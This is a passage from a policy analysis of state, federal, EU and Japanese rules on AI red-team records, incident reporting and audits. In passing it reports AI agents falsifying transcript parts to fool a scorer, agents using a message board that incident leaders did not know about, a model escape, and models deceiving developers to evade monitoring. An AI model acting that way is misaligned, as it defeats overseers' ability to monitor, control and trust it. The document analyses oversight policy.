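Both state laws concern only catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Most failures that red teams find are much less serious. A developer could delete its records of a chatbot claiming to be human, or of testers' doubts about a sycophantic update, without breaking either law.

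According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a California developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This rule does not cover material that was never part of the document. For example, if a developer's report summarises 300 red-team transcripts in one sentence, the rule does not require the developer to keep the transcripts.

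Five years can also be short for a model that stays in use. Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2027 and withdraws it in March 2031. If the five years run from publication, the developer could discard the redacted parts of its launch report in March 2032, only a year after withdrawing the model. A ten-year period starting at release would end in March 2037.

### New York's lost duty to make tests repeatable

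New York originally required much more. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The developer of the model withdrawn in March 2031 would have had to keep it until March 2036.

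The amending act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), removes this duty to make tests repeatable. It repeals the entire original article and replaces it with text close to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature when she signed the original. She objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of the original ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", because developers could disagree about what was unreasonable. It applies less to the duty to make tests repeatable, which was one of the more specific parts of the law.

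The amendments also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers no longer have to make named senior staff responsible for compliance. The original text prohibited both false statements and knowing omissions in the required documents. The new text prohibits materially false or misleading statements, which may cover some omissions, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

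The lost duty applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and a red team that adapts to every reply may not get the same conversations when it repeats a procedure. A second team could still have used the original instructions, model version, number of attempts and judging rule to check whether its success rate was similar. However, the law gave outsiders no explicit right to see the test records. The attorney general could ask for a developer's safety protocol, but anyone who wanted to repeat a test would probably have needed the developer's cooperation or a court order.

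New York could still restore some of the requirements it dropped. The amended law lets the state office that administers it consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The law's examples concern incidents and safety frameworks, so a developer might challenge a rule requiring detailed test records.

### From records to approval in the Japanese guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) covers much of what the state laws leave out. It divides an exercise into 15 steps, and the last seven deal with what happens to the results:

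- **Step 9, records:** The team saves every log that its automated tools can produce. For manual attacks, it sets up a proxy, a program between the tester and the system, to capture everything the tester sends. When an attack succeeds, the team also takes screenshots and notes how far the effects reached.
- **Step 10, closing down:** The person who planned the attacks tells the system's managers that they are over. The managers suspend or delete test accounts and restore any defences they had relaxed.
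- **Step 11, analysis:** The planner and the managers work out what damage each weakness could do. If one is serious and urgent, the team tells the people concerned immediately, without waiting for a report.
- **Step 12, red-team report and review:** The planner writes up the dates, conditions and scenarios. For each successful attack, the report gives its aim, the actual messages and replies, why the team considered it a success, and whether the system's operator noticed. The managers and others involved check the report for factual errors.
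- **Step 13, final report:** The managers write their own report, adding the likely effect on the business and possible fixes. They present it to senior management if necessary.
- **Step 14, plan for fixes:** The managers set priorities and consult the security and risk departments. Senior management approves the plan, and the red team disbands.
- **Step 15, follow-up:** Management reviews progress, and somebody checks the fixes, with another round of red-teaming if necessary.

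The instruction in step 11 to report urgent problems immediately might have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when the leaders responsible for incident response did not hear about the agents' message board.

The guide is weaker on independence, because the managers of the tested system comment on the red team's report and then write the final one. They know the business best, but they have reasons to play down an expensive fault. An organisation should give senior management both reports, so that senior managers can ask why a finding is rated "serious" in one and "minor" in the other. It should also keep at least one member of the red team available after step 14, because nobody knows at that point whether the fixes work.

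For manual attacks, the guide tells teams to capture what testers send and to take screenshots when an attack succeeds. Teams should go beyond this and make sure the proxy also saves the replies to attacks that seemed to fail, because a second annotator may judge that some of them succeeded.

### What outsiders can check under SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own safety practices and relies on public bodies to verify the companies' claims. The law gives the public only a small role in verification.

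Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a safety framework and a report on each new model. If the developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In each model report, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Readers can therefore notice if a developer promised outside testing in its framework but reported none.

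Outsiders cannot use these documents to check whether the results are right. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for the disclosures. A developer might satisfy the law by writing only that extensive expert testing had found the risk to be low. A critic would have something to examine only if the developer gave details, such as that six biologists made 60 attempts and got useful help with a weapon in two.

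A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. The office would need more than a summary to tell whether a developer had tested thoroughly.

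A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors still thought California needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. In their view, the state also had yet to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be. People with the expertise to advise on such choices often move between the state and the companies. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

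### When a company has to report an incident

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York will allow 72 hours, starting when a developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. The second condition makes it harder for a developer to gain time by putting off the decision. In both states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code gives signatories between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the kind of incident.

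The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Both states count four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their theft or alteration, if this causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

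The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so it could probably qualify only as deception. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their transcripts to fool a scorer. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, but this test measured hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the forgeries did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police would not fit any of the four kinds of incident. Anthropic's 81-day delay in telling the police would not have broken either state's deadline.

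The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt. Developers would then have much less room to argue that an escape like the one in July was not reportable. They might also report many minor escapes, and the government would need enough staff to work out which ones mattered.

State reporting deadlines start only when the developer knows about a problem, so they don't help if nobody at the company has noticed it. The public will also learn little about individual cases, because both states exempt incident reports from public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and New York will follow a year later. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may have to leave out details that would identify the developer.

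### Proposals for mandatory audits

An auditor could examine the records that the public can't see, but both states dropped proposals to require audits. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. The first version of New York's bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required an annual audit report signed by the lead auditor, but the version Hochul signed did not.

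Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois has since become the first state to require annual independent audits. The requirement begins in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In New York, a bill introduced in the State Senate in May would add audits to the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026).

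| | Illinois law | New York bill | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in July 2026 | Introduced in May 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer complies | Whether it follows its own framework, redacts properly and makes accurate public statements | Whether it follows its own framework and, for the largest developers, whether its safeguards are adequate |
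| Who may audit | An independent third party | A firm with no financial stake, and state accreditation from 2029 | A firm with no financial stake; for the largest developers' safeguards, one with a federal licence |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, plus a report on safeguards at least every six months for the largest developers |

Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as under deliberation. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, a member will have to introduce it again.

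Audits that check only whether a company followed its own framework share a weakness with the White House accord, since the framework itself may be too lax. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by having licensed organisations judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. This is harder to judge. The bill defines adequate protection as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so two competent auditors could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions.

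The bill also requires the annual audit report to list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kind of information they reviewed. The developer must keep the report for as long as its model is deployed, plus five years. But the developer may stop auditors from copying documents or taking notes for security reasons. Without notes, an auditor will find it hard to defend a conclusion a year later. The developer could reduce this problem by storing the auditor's notes on its own premises, sealed so that only the auditor and the government could read them.

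### A standard for reporting evaluations

Readers of an audit also need to know how the auditors worked. The 2025 proposal *Audit Cards* lists six kinds of information an evaluation report should contain: who the auditors were, what they set out to test, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the results. The researchers compared existing reports with this list and found that most left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the auditors' access to the model.

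SB 53 requires little of this information. Developers must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but they could satisfy that by naming a firm and describing its task in a sentence. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to the proposal. It would require six-monthly reports on the largest developers to state the scope, period, materials and methods, and any limits on the auditor's access.

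A reporting standard for red-teaming should also require companies to state their definition of harm, the number of attempts, and who or what judged the results, so that readers can interpret an attack success rate.

### Whether paperwork takes time from testing

Developers can reasonably object that writing reports takes staff away from looking for faults. Suppose a red team of ten people has four weeks, or 1,600 hours. Writing separate 40-hour reports for California, New York, Illinois and the EU would take up a tenth of that time. Having to write reports might also change what the team tests, since a familiar risk with an agreed measure is easier to write up than an unusual one.

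The state laws reduce some of this work. A developer can include the required information in its system card instead of a separate document, and both states may also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Some records also take much less work than others. Software can save transcripts, settings and scores while a tester works, but somebody has to write a summary, and lawyers may want to check it. New York dropped a requirement to keep test details, though software could have done much of that, and kept the requirement to publish summaries. If the aim was to save testers' time, keeping the records and shortening the summaries would have made more sense.

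Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A developer that promises 200 hours of expert red-teaming and does 150 may be fined, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it broke a promise of "appropriate testing". The New York audit bill would have auditors point out where a framework needs more detail, and a companion bill from the New York State Senate (2026) would set minimum standards for frameworks. Minimum standards are the better remedy, because a developer could ignore an auditor's request for detail.

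### Whether legal risk discourages honest records

Managers who fear lawsuits have a reason to keep testers' warnings informal, and lawyers may soften a finding before anyone records it. The exemptions from public records laws keep reports away from journalists and competitors, but neither state law stops a court from ordering a developer to produce its internal files.

A strong objection to relying on voluntary records is that a company that writes down a warning and releases the model anyway creates evidence for a future lawsuit, while a competitor that writes nothing down creates none. A duty to record warnings would put both in the same position, because the competitor would break the rule by keeping no record. Someone could still comply by writing a bland entry, so the rule should require material that is hard to soften, such as the original transcripts and each annotator's vote.

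The FRONTIER Act gives auditors a reason to record the weaknesses they find. A licensed auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection. It would have a defence if it had reported the weakness and recommended sufficient fixes, and the developer had failed to make them. A similar rule could protect a company's own testers and managers, although it would have to leave the company liable for ignoring their warnings.

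Keeping more records also creates a security risk. A complete archive of successful attacks would be useful to criminals, and a developer that kept it for ten years would have to protect it throughout. The Japanese guide calls for strict security for red-team reports. For the most dangerous attacks, a law could let developers keep the working details in a separate store that very few people could access, as long as the main file showed that the test took place, who judged it and what they decided.

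Testers also need protection if they are to write frankly. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and monthly updates on the investigation. The protection applies to employees, so it appears to exclude the contractors and outside experts who do much of the red-teaming. The first draft of New York's RAISE Act covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the amended act has no section protecting workers who report a danger.
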